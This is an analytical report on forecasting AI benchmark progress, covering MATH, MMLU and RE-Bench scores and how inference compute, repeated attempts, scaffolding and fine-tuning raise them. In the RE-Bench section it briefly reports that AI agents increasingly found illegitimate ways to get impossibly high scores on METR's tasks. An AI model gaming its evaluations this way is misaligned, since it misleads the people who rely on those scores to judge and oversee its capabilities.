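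The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes were only about $80 per participant for each benchmark. The failure also doesn't seem to have been limited to a few careless people. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland reports finishing 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 round, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Its members could draw distributions of any shape, and they were predicting the MATH score for 2026, so a day's difference in publication hardly mattered. They gave about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by then, and Minerva reached 50.3% four years early. This is the best evidence that the 2021 contest's low forecasts were not merely a product of its rules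 and prizes. But it is only one more forecast, and Samotsvety presumably relied on much of the same published evidence.

Machine-learning researchers would probably not have predicted better than the forecasters. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters predicted a score as high as 52% for 2025, and he was unsure whether his own range would have reached 50%. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing models.

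MMLU is a useful comparison because GPT-3 had already scored 43.9% on it in 2020, well above the 25% or so expected from random guessing. The forecasts for MMLU were still ten points too low, so the forecasters had underestimated how fast language models were improving in general, as well as misjudging a new benchmark. Their error was nearly four times as large on MATH, where few methods had been tried and a large gain in ability had barely shown up in the scores.

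### The forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour on them and estimated the MATH score in several ways. The score had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out, and extending that rate would have given 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a large early gain, so they assumed 60% of the earlier rate, which gave 71%. An estimate based on a list of likely improvements to Minerva also came to about 71%. Steinhardt allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, then raised his median to 73%, partly because the crowd forecast on Metaculus was 74%.

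The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. OpenAI researchers achieved it by fine-tuning GPT-4 to solve mathematics problems step by step. On MMLU, his median was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. The Hypermind forecasters, who had about a month longer, did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Two good forecasts don't prove much about Steinhardt's skill, but he had published his reasoning in advance, so he could check whether the gains came from where he expected.

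| Source of improvement on MATH | Steinhardt's estimate in 2022 | His estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than majority voting to choose an answer | 8 points, up to 25 | None that counted |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2 | 5 |
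| More training data in general | Not listed | 2 |

The 2023 estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3. They are educated guesses, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training details. The eight points for written-out reasoning are especially uncertain. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to training problems, kept those that reached the correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. They did this only to make the format of the solutions consistent, but Steinhardt suspected that it also improved accuracy, because a similar procedure had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%.

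His total was close, but several of the individual estimates were not. He forgot that companies usually train larger models on more data. He also assumed that each record-setting model would keep the advantages of the previous one, but the OpenAI model was trained on only 1.5 billion tokens of specialised mathematical data, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. And he expected better reasoning to come from better prompts, not from training a model on its own successful solutions.

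The OpenAI researchers made the improvement Steinhardt had rated most promising by training a second model to judge solutions and using it in place of the majority vote. This added about ten points, but they had trained the second model on data that the contest rules excluded, so the official result stayed at 69.6% when it could have been close to 80%. The higher score would still have been within Steinhardt's range, but above his median instead of below it.

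Scores kept rising after that. Barnett (2021) had asked Metaculus users, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, for the best score by the start of 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. In 2021, Hypermind forecasters had expected 52% by the middle of 2025.

### The 2022 tournament

A larger group forecast scores on the same two benchmarks soon after Minerva appeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier questions. They first forecast individually, then discussed their disagreements and could revise their answers.

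According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%. The superforecasters had evidently not accounted for Minerva, which came out close to the deadline for that stage. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the Hypermind result as a warning against underestimating progress. The AI experts' median was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own forecast for that year.

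Both groups still underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts gave a 21.4% probability to the MATH outcome that occurred, and superforecasters gave it 9.3%. For MMLU, the probabilities were 25% and 7.2%. By the final stage, MATH was no longer new and its scores were no longer near the bottom of the scale, so the difficulty of interpreting a few low scores can't explain these misses.

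One or two such misses prove little, but progress was also faster than expected on two other AI questions the institute reports. One concerned QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and the other was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have implied about a 1-in-500 chance of all of them. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so this figure overstates how wrong the experts were.

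Across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts were in their own fields, so their lower probabilities don't seem to reflect weaker forecasting in general. Both groups expected faster progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, which shows they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

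## RE-Bench: how it is scored and how fast its scores rose

METR released RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) in November 2024 to measure how well AI agents can do machine-learning research. In each of its seven tasks, the agent gets some working code and has to improve its performance. Unlike MATH problems, these tasks have no single correct answer. An agent can nearly always improve on its last solution, so scores depend heavily on how long it works and how many times it tries.

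### The seven tasks and the normalised score

Binksmith and colleagues group the tasks by what they measure. Two measure speed, such as how fast the agent can make a small program run on a graphics chip. Three measure loss, a gauge of a model's prediction errors, where lower is better. The last two measure how often the agent's product succeeds. In one, the agent fine-tunes GPT-2 to answer questions, and in the other it builds a scaffold that helps a language model solve programming-contest problems in Rust.

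In one of the speed tasks, Optimise LLM Foundry, the agent receives a script that takes 300 seconds to fine-tune a language model and must make it faster. The human reference solution takes 94 seconds. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), that model reduced the time to 47 seconds.

Nobody can average seconds with prediction errors, so METR converts every result to a normalised score, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The benchmark score is the average over the tasks. The simplest conversion would be

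normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro's script, this gives (47 − 300) / (94 − 300), or 1.23. But one could reasonably consider going from 100 seconds to 50 as impressive as going from 300 to 150, and use the logarithm of the running time instead, which would give the same script 1.60. Google DeepMind doesn't give its formula and describes the result as double the human baseline, which matches the halved running time. Choosing 1.60 over 1.23 would raise a five-task average by 0.07.

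Comparisons between models are still valid as long as everyone uses the same conversion. But a score of 1.2 doesn't mean a model is 20% better than an expert, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 may be easier or harder than one from 1.0 to 1.2.

### What human experts scored

To compare the agents with people, METR tested 70 skilled machine-learning engineers, whom it found through its professional network, its own hiring process and leading doctoral programmes, according to Binksmith and colleagues.

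| Human result | Time limit | Normalised score | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 2 hours | 0.05 | Not given |
| 90th percentile | 2 hours | 0.20 | Not given |
| Median expert | 8 hours | 0.66 | $1,500 |
| 90th percentile | 8 hours | 1.22 | Not given |
| Best of 8 attempts | 8 hours each | 1.27 | $10,000 |

The median expert had barely improved on the starting code after two hours, but was two-thirds of the way to the reference solution after eight. Comparisons between AI systems and people on this benchmark therefore depend heavily on the time limit. A system that scored 0.3 would beat nine out of ten experts at two hours but lose to the median expert at eight.

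Skill matters about as much as the number of attempts. The best of eight attempts scored only slightly more than a single attempt at the 90th percentile. This is expected, because the best of eight randomly chosen people ranks at about the 89th percentile on average. Binksmith and colleagues point out that hiring one very good engineer could be cheaper than paying eight typical ones and keeping the best result.

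### How AI systems reached 0.6

By the end of 2024 the best AI score was 0.61, from the newer of two Anthropic models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used a very simple scaffold called Modular, which lets a model run code, see the output and try again. The model made 128 independent half-hour attempts at each task, and only the highest score counted. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.60 with the AIDE scaffold and 16 two-hour attempts.

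| Model | Attempts per task | Total time per task | Estimated cost | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older) | 128 of 30 minutes | 64 hours | $1,500 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer) | 128 of 30 minutes | 64 hours | $1,300 | 0.61 |
| o1-preview | 16 of 2 hours | 32 hours | $600 | 0.60 |

The two Claude models had the same scaffold, time limit and number of attempts, so the 0.22 difference between their scores must come almost entirely from the model. Many attempts alone were not enough to reach 0.6. The comparison with o1-preview is harder to interpret because the model, the scaffold and the length of the attempts all differed.

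Whether Claude's 0.61 was close to human performance depends on whether the comparison holds total hours or cost equal. Eight experts working eight hours each also spend 64 hours in total, and their best attempt scored 1.27, about twice Claude's score, but they cost around $10,000. Claude's attempts cost roughly $1,300, enough to hire one median expert for most of a day, and that expert would score about the same as Claude. Claude's attempts can also run in parallel, so 64 hours of work need not take 64 hours.

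The models looked weaker with smaller budgets. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh, put leading models between the 10th and 40th percentiles of human experts over eight hours. Taking the best of several independent runs raised their ranking considerably, but not to the level of the top experts.

Counting only an agent's best attempt is fairer on RE-Bench than it would be on SWE-bench Verified, where the tests are hidden. On most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can measure its own score as it works, so it can tell which attempt was best.

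### The levelling-off that METR's staff expected

METR's staff had expected the models to do much worse. One of them, joelbkr, recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026) that before collecting data they were quietly confident that the tasks were far beyond models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the first graphs showed scores rising steadily with more attempts, they all thought the curve would soon level off. It even seemed to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but it kept rising when they collected more data.

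The staff had built the benchmark and had already seen some of the results, so they knew far more about RE-Bench than the contestants in 2021 knew about MATH. They seem to have judged the tasks' difficulty partly by how clumsy the models looked while working, which is natural but is a poor guide to the best result in a hundred tries. joelbkr wrote the post from memory more than a year later and doesn't give the scores the staff had expected, so we can't tell how large their error was.

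An agent's score usually plateaus within a single attempt, even if the agent keeps working. The continuing gains came from starting again. As joelbkr notes, a scaffold can do this automatically by running several short attempts in sequence and submitting the best one. A forecaster who had seen only single long runs would reasonably have expected a plateau, and would have underestimated what the same model could achieve with a trivial change of scaffold.

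The line also seems to be straight only on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of attempts adds about the same amount to the score. On that pattern, going from 64 attempts to 128 helps as much as going from one to two, but takes 64 extra attempts instead of one. A reader replied to the post that logarithmic gains are the most anyone should expect from this method, and that the real gains would probably be somewhat smaller. Extra attempts therefore raised scores more than METR's staff had thought they would, but with diminishing returns.

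### From the median expert to 1.27

On 16 April 2025, METR published an evaluation of two newer OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. With a total of 32 hours, o4-mini had a higher average score across five tasks than the median human expert. Binksmith and colleagues counted this as passing the median expert, about five months after the benchmark came out. They had to read the score off a graph, so the exact figure is uncertain.

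The other model, o3, did worse than some other models on RE-Bench but performed well on METR's much broader set of almost 200 tasks. In the LessWrong discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, one participant guessed that o3's training tasks had been more like those in the broader set. Another advised against reading much into the result, because it was based on only five tasks.

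The next large rise came in November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the method. The company used METR's Modular scaffold with few changes and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task, the same as o1-preview had a year earlier. To estimate the best score that 16 attempts typically achieve, it ran each task 24 times, drew many random samples of 16 from those runs and took the highest score in each sample. The spread of those highest scores shows how much the result depends on chance.

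Google DeepMind left out two tasks, fine-tuning GPT-2 and building the Rust scaffold, because they require internet access. These are the only two scored by how often the agent's product succeeds, so Google DeepMind's average covers only speed and loss.

Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over the earlier Gemini 2.5 models was also uneven. The new model scored roughly twice as high as they did on Optimise LLM Foundry and on a task called Scaling Law Experiment, and about the same on the other three tasks. With only five tasks, a change in two of them moves the average a lot. If two scores rise from 0.6 to 1.2 and the other three don't change, the average rises by 0.24.

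On Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't see its score, so it can't choose its best attempt, and Google DeepMind used the average of all the runs instead of the highest. Since extra attempts can't raise an average, the doubled score must come from a better model, or possibly from the small changes to the scaffold.

Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro's overall score as 1.13, the figure used to resolve the AI Digest survey's question about RE-Bench. In February 2026, Google DeepMind gave the same model's score as 1.04, without explaining the difference. Both scores are well above the 0.61 of late 2024, but the 0.09 difference leaves about a fifth of the year's rise of roughly 0.5 uncertain.

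The same February model card gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 1.27, the latest result on the normalised scale and up 0.23 from 1.04 three months earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Deep Think mode, which uses more inference compute and may explain part of the gain. Its score equals the best of eight human attempts, but the human figure covers all seven tasks. Google's most recent description of its method covers five, and nobody has published human averages for just those five.

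Google did not produce a new score for its next model because it saw no material increase in the relevant abilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) relied instead on the safety tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The same tasks, marked pass or fail

Other results from 2026 look like RE-Bench scores but are scored differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined RE-Bench with two other groups of tasks to estimate models' time horizons. A time horizon is based on how often a model succeeds, so METR had to turn each RE-Bench score into a pass or a fail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists the pass rates from METR's published records for 36 models.

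| Model | Normalised score, usually from the best attempt | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older) | 0.39 | 8% |
| o1-preview | 0.60 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer) | 0.61 | 9% |
| o4-mini | Above the median expert | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.04 or 1.13 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No published score | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.27 | No published rate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No published score | 97% |

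The pass rate column reflects typical attempts, while most scores in the normalised column come from the best of many. A pass rate also ignores any improvement that doesn't cross the pass mark, so a model that gets most of the way there on every task has the same pass rate of zero as one that achieves nothing. This may be why the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet models have almost the same pass rate, although their normalised scores are 0.61 and 0.39.

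The pass rates from late 2024 put RE-Bench near its floor, much like FrontierMath at 2%, but the normalised scores for the same models and tasks showed that progress was well under way. If the highest possible average is about 1.8, then 0.61 is a third of the maximum, which is already in the steep part of an S-shaped curve. A forecaster therefore has to check how many attempts the score allows and whether it gives credit for partial progress before deciding where a new benchmark is on its curve.

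Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly saturated the pass-or-fail version at 97%, while the normalised score still has room to rise. It scored 35 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who extended the trend up to GPT-5 (38%) or Gemini 3 Pro would not have expected a score near 97% by early 2026.

Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have had a higher normalised score than Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had evaluated them. METR's pass rates support this for Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate is much higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but not for GPT-5.2, whose rate is the same. So 1.13, the highest published score, was probably not the highest that a model could have reached at the end of 2025.

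Small differences between pass rates mean little, because the rates come from seven tasks and few attempts. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, matches 38 passes in 39 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex has a lower rate than the older GPT-5, at 25% against 38%. The rates for o3 and o4-mini are almost level, at 19% and 18%, which supports the advice on LessWrong not to make much of o3's poor results on five tasks.

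### How much room is left, and what the tasks leave out

The highest possible score is only an estimate. Epoch AI's estimated maximums for the seven tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. They come from the survey's background material, which estimates what people could achieve with a week per task. Binksmith and colleagues estimate the highest average score at 1.5 to 1.8 within a week and around 2.0 with no time limit. An AI system that can make thousands of attempts might exceed any of these figures.

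Leaving out tasks makes the maximum more uncertain. The average maximum for the remaining five tasks can be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two of the seven are missing. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27 is a five-task average, it could be anywhere from 63% to 82% of the maximum. Scores could easily keep rising quickly if it is 63%, but their growth would probably start to slow if it is 82%.

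RE-Bench also tests only some of what researchers do. Epoch AI describes the tasks as "clean", with good feedback and little need to do several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. joelbkr also thinks RE-Bench is probably easier for AI systems than other tasks that take people equally long. Quick feedback helps a system that can try many ideas. A researcher who has to wait weeks to learn whether an idea worked can't simply make 128 attempts and keep the best, so the gains from repetition on RE-Bench may not carry over to that kind of work.

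An agent that can see its score can try to raise it by cheating. METR reported in June 2025 that AI systems were increasingly finding illegitimate ways to get impossibly high scores on its tasks. Cheating is especially hard to identify on open-ended tasks, because a suspiciously good result may be a real discovery. Taking the highest score from many attempts makes the problem worse, since one undetected cheat in 128 attempts is enough to determine the result.

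Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench as an early warning of AI systems that could automate its own research. It reasons that models are unlikely to speed up AI progress much while their scores on such a narrow set of tasks remain low. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score was well above that of the human reference solutions, but the company still placed the model below its alert threshold. By October 2026, the company was also using broader evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a holistic assessment of these risks, which found that AI was automating some components of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

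## How inference compute, scaffolding and fine-tuning raise a score

RE-Bench scores rose partly because models improved and partly because evaluators let them make many attempts. Extra inference compute, better scaffolds and fine-tuning work for different reasons and stop helping at different points, so a forecaster who expects evaluators to get better results from a model needs to know which of these methods they have yet to use.

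### Longer reasoning

A model can use extra inference compute within a single attempt by writing more reasoning before it answers or, if it has tools, by running more commands and reading more results. This lets it correct its mistakes and try a second approach when the first fails.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect by raising token limits far above usual. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all with the same scaffold.

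| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
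| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and its margin of ±11 points is almost as large as the gain. The models could also submit several answers in one run, so longer reasoning doesn't account for all of the improvement. Still, the benchmarks clearly differ, since HealthBench scores hardly moved when the limit rose more than 600-fold.

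The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual token limits were already high. *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this and related work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. Most of that gain comes before the usual limit.

AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a system can check its own work, for example by running code. The HealthBench results fit this view, since a model can't find out whether its medical advice was good. The Humanity's Last Exam results fit it less well, because the models had no tools on that benchmark either and still gained about 8 points without being told whether their answers were right.

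Longer tasks also need more tokens. In AISI's data on software and security tasks, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which can distort trends as well as scores. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models could complete security tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones did, so the past year's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Someone who extends a trend measured under a tight limit will forecast too low if evaluators later relax it.

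### Repeated attempts

The other way to use inference compute is to start again. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, 16 attempts give 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%, and 128 attempts give over 99%.

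A best-of-k score assumes that a checker can pick out the successful attempt. Tests can do this for some programming tasks, and proof checkers can for formal proofs. Without a checker, submitting one of the 128 attempts at random succeeds only 5% of the time.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on having an answer key. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was right on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts, on 98.4%. They also selected answers without the key, either by majority vote or with a second model that rated the solutions. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the accuracy of the most improved method only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

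Voting raised Minerva's score a great deal, but the gains soon level off. After a few hundred attempts, the most common answer is usually clear, and if it is wrong, more attempts won't correct it. The 98.4% may also slightly overstate the model's ability, because MATH is scored only on the final answer and 10,000 attempts give the model many chances to guess correctly.

Feedback can also help a model within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models change their answers. Resubmitting added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they weren't. The 9.3-point gain also depended on the answer key, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

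When the total token budget is fixed, making more attempts means making each one shorter. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run with 5 million tokens succeeded 41.7% of the time, while at least one of ten runs with a tenth of the tokens each succeeded 60.6% of the time. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget this way added less than 3 points on average, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A hard mathematics problem may need more work than a short run allows, and then extra runs don't help. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that best-of-k will raise a future model's score as much as it raised those of earlier models.

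### Why the gains slow down

Real tasks don't all have the same p, and this makes repeated attempts much less effective than the formula predicts. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model might have a 45% chance of solving each of ten tasks, a 1% chance on each of fifty and no chance on the other forty. Its average success rate on a single attempt is still 5%.

| Attempts per task | Score if every task has p = 5% | Score on the mixed benchmark |
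|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 16 | 56% | 17% |
| 128 | Over 99% | 46% |
| 1,024 | Over 99% | 60% |

The model soon solves the ten easy tasks, and further attempts on them don't raise the score. It solves the fifty hard ones more slowly. The score cannot pass 60%, however many attempts the model gets, because p, its chance of success on each attempt, is zero for the other forty tasks.

Brown and colleagues saw a similar slowdown on SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each. If every attempt at every task had a 15.9% chance of success, five attempts per task would have solved 58%. Five attempts actually solved 29.6%, and 250 attempts solved 56%, still well above the 43% that the best published system solved with a single attempt. Five DeepSeek attempts per task cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark, while one attempt per task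 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how fast the average score should rise with the number of attempts, k. The failure rate on each problem shrinks exponentially with k, but the average over problems follows a power law. Once the model solves most of the problems, the share it still fails is roughly proportional to k^(−b), where b depends on how many problems have a p (the chance of success in one attempt) very close to zero. If the values of p are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, b is 1, and doubling the attempts halves the remaining failures. If more of them are near zero, b might be 0.5, and halving the failures takes four times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both the exponential and the power-law pattern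 with small language models on 128 MATH problems.

Forecasters can therefore predict a best-of-k score by running fewer than k attempts, estimating how p varies between tasks, and calculating the score from that estimate. In tests on simulated data, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a curve to the average scores. But it needs results for each task, and most published scores give only the average.

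RE-Bench gives partial credit, so an agent's best score can keep rising after its first success. The returns from more attempts should diminish here too. If the agent's scores follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Each further doubling of attempts adds less, and going from 64 to 128 adds about 0.25 standard deviations. For returns to be exactly logarithmic, with the same gain from every doubling, exceptionally high scores would have to be more common than in a bell curve.

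### The dispute over logarithmic returns

Scores also often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model uses to reason. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force sampling produces much the same line over the range where most of the gains occur. The chart OpenAI published for o1 therefore can't show whether the model reasons better or does something equivalent to trying many times. The article's guess is that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

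Some researchers hope to find conditions under which the returns are better. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* poses the question for a system that thinks harder about what to do next without gathering any new information. The answer might not apply to a coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message, because the agent learns something it could not have learned by thinking alone.

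A score can also follow a logarithmic curve when the model uses its extra compute well. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, or somewhat more slowly. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take a person about a minute, ten minutes, a hundred minutes and so on. Each tenfold increase in the token budget then lets the model complete one more group, and the score rises by the same amount each time. The curve is logarithmic because of how the designers chose the tasks, even though ten times as many tokens let the model complete tasks that take a person ten times as long.

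Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that the compute a model needs grows in proportion to task length up to some point, after which further gains take much more compute. For better models, that point comes at longer tasks. It helps a forecaster to know whether a published score comes from before or after that point. If the model was still making good progress when its compute budget ran out, a larger budget could raise the score a lot.

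### Scaffolding

Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Each run could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model scored about 33% with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it.

The best scaffolds on such leaderboards typically use more inference compute and are designed using knowledge of the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, they might have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test that reproduces it and trying again. This helps because the model doesn't have to work out the procedure itself. Some of the 29-point gap may also come from differences between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

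More recent comparisons mostly show smaller gaps.

- Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.
- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on the same benchmark when it moved from a public scaffold to one built by its own developer, xAI.
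- METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for the specialised coding scaffolds of Anthropic and OpenAI over METR's own general ones, at least for the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) described a more controlled test, in which three open-weight models each attempted 642 tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for searching and editing files. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. The effects of model and scaffold are larger than these percentages suggest. If about half of the runs succeeded, success rates typically differed by roughly 8 percentage points between models and 3 between scaffolds.

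The scaffold had a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. On any benchmark with a spending limit, a cheaper scaffold leaves money for further attempts.

The controlled result doesn't contradict the larger gaps, because comparing three general-purpose scaffolds can't show how much a team could gain by designing one for the benchmark. However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* acknowledges that public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so nobody can tell which part produced the gain. Extra attempts or a larger budget may account for some of it.

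Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a leaderboard covering several agent benchmarks, and they think the scaffold matters almost as much as the model in some cases. The evidence suggests that a scaffold helps most when it removes an obstacle for the model, such as a missing tool or a tight message limit. Once a decent general scaffold has done that, switching to another probably adds a few points. A forecaster can therefore expect scaffolding to raise scores a lot on a new benchmark that people have only run with a basic setup, and much less on one where teams have competed for a year.

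### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can raise a score in several ways, which have very different implications for the future. The simplest is teaching the model the required answer format. Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems but writes only half of its correct answers in a form the scorer accepts, so it scores 20%. A small amount of training on correctly formatted answers could raise the score to 40%, but no further, because the model can't solve any more problems than before.

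Training can also teach the skill itself, as Minerva's mathematical training did. This gain has no such obvious limit, though it depends on having enough good material or a reliable way to grade the model's practice attempts. It should appear on new problems of the same kind, but if the developer trains on close copies of the test tasks, the score can rise without any improvement on new tasks.

In practice, people outside an AI company can't easily tell these effects apart. An evaluator can check for a format problem by scoring the original model's answers by hand, and for copying by writing fresh tasks, but neither check is routine. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks have ended up in models' training data, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. Anyone forecasting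 scores on a contaminated benchmark has to allow for them rising faster than the underlying skill.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. He looked at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. He assumed that 3.7 Sonnet started from the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He drew a line through 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different reasoning lengths and used it to estimate what the model would have scored with as few tokens as 3.5 Sonnet used. The difference between this estimate and 3.5 Sonnet's score is the gain from training at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from reasoning for longer.

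| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Earlier work at Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. It counted everything the model gained with its reasoning mode switched off as a benefit of training, but even in that mode the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. Ord's method corrects for this. It relies on a straight line, which can't be right for scores near 0% or 100%, but he reports that an S-curve also attributes more of the gain to longer reasoning than to training. The estimates cover one pair of models from one company, so they don't show whether the gains in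 later models split the same way.

### Three benchmarks that may understate AI systems

Many evaluations give AI systems much less time or money than the people they are compared with. joelbkr and a colleague at METR argue that this makes many benchmark scores too low. They say a fair test lets a system continue until its performance levels off or it has cost more than a person would.

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to fine-tune a language model. Agents usually stop early, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models work for only two to four hours on average. PostTrainBench reports that longer runs tend to score higher. Even a full ten-hour run would cost far less than the professional fine-tuning used as the human comparison.

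PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. People with doctoral training in the field scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long, and their score is that of the best of three people. joelbkr accepts that the agents' shorter time limit was reasonable in April 2025, when models stopped improving after a few hours, but expects models from a year later to make good use of more time.

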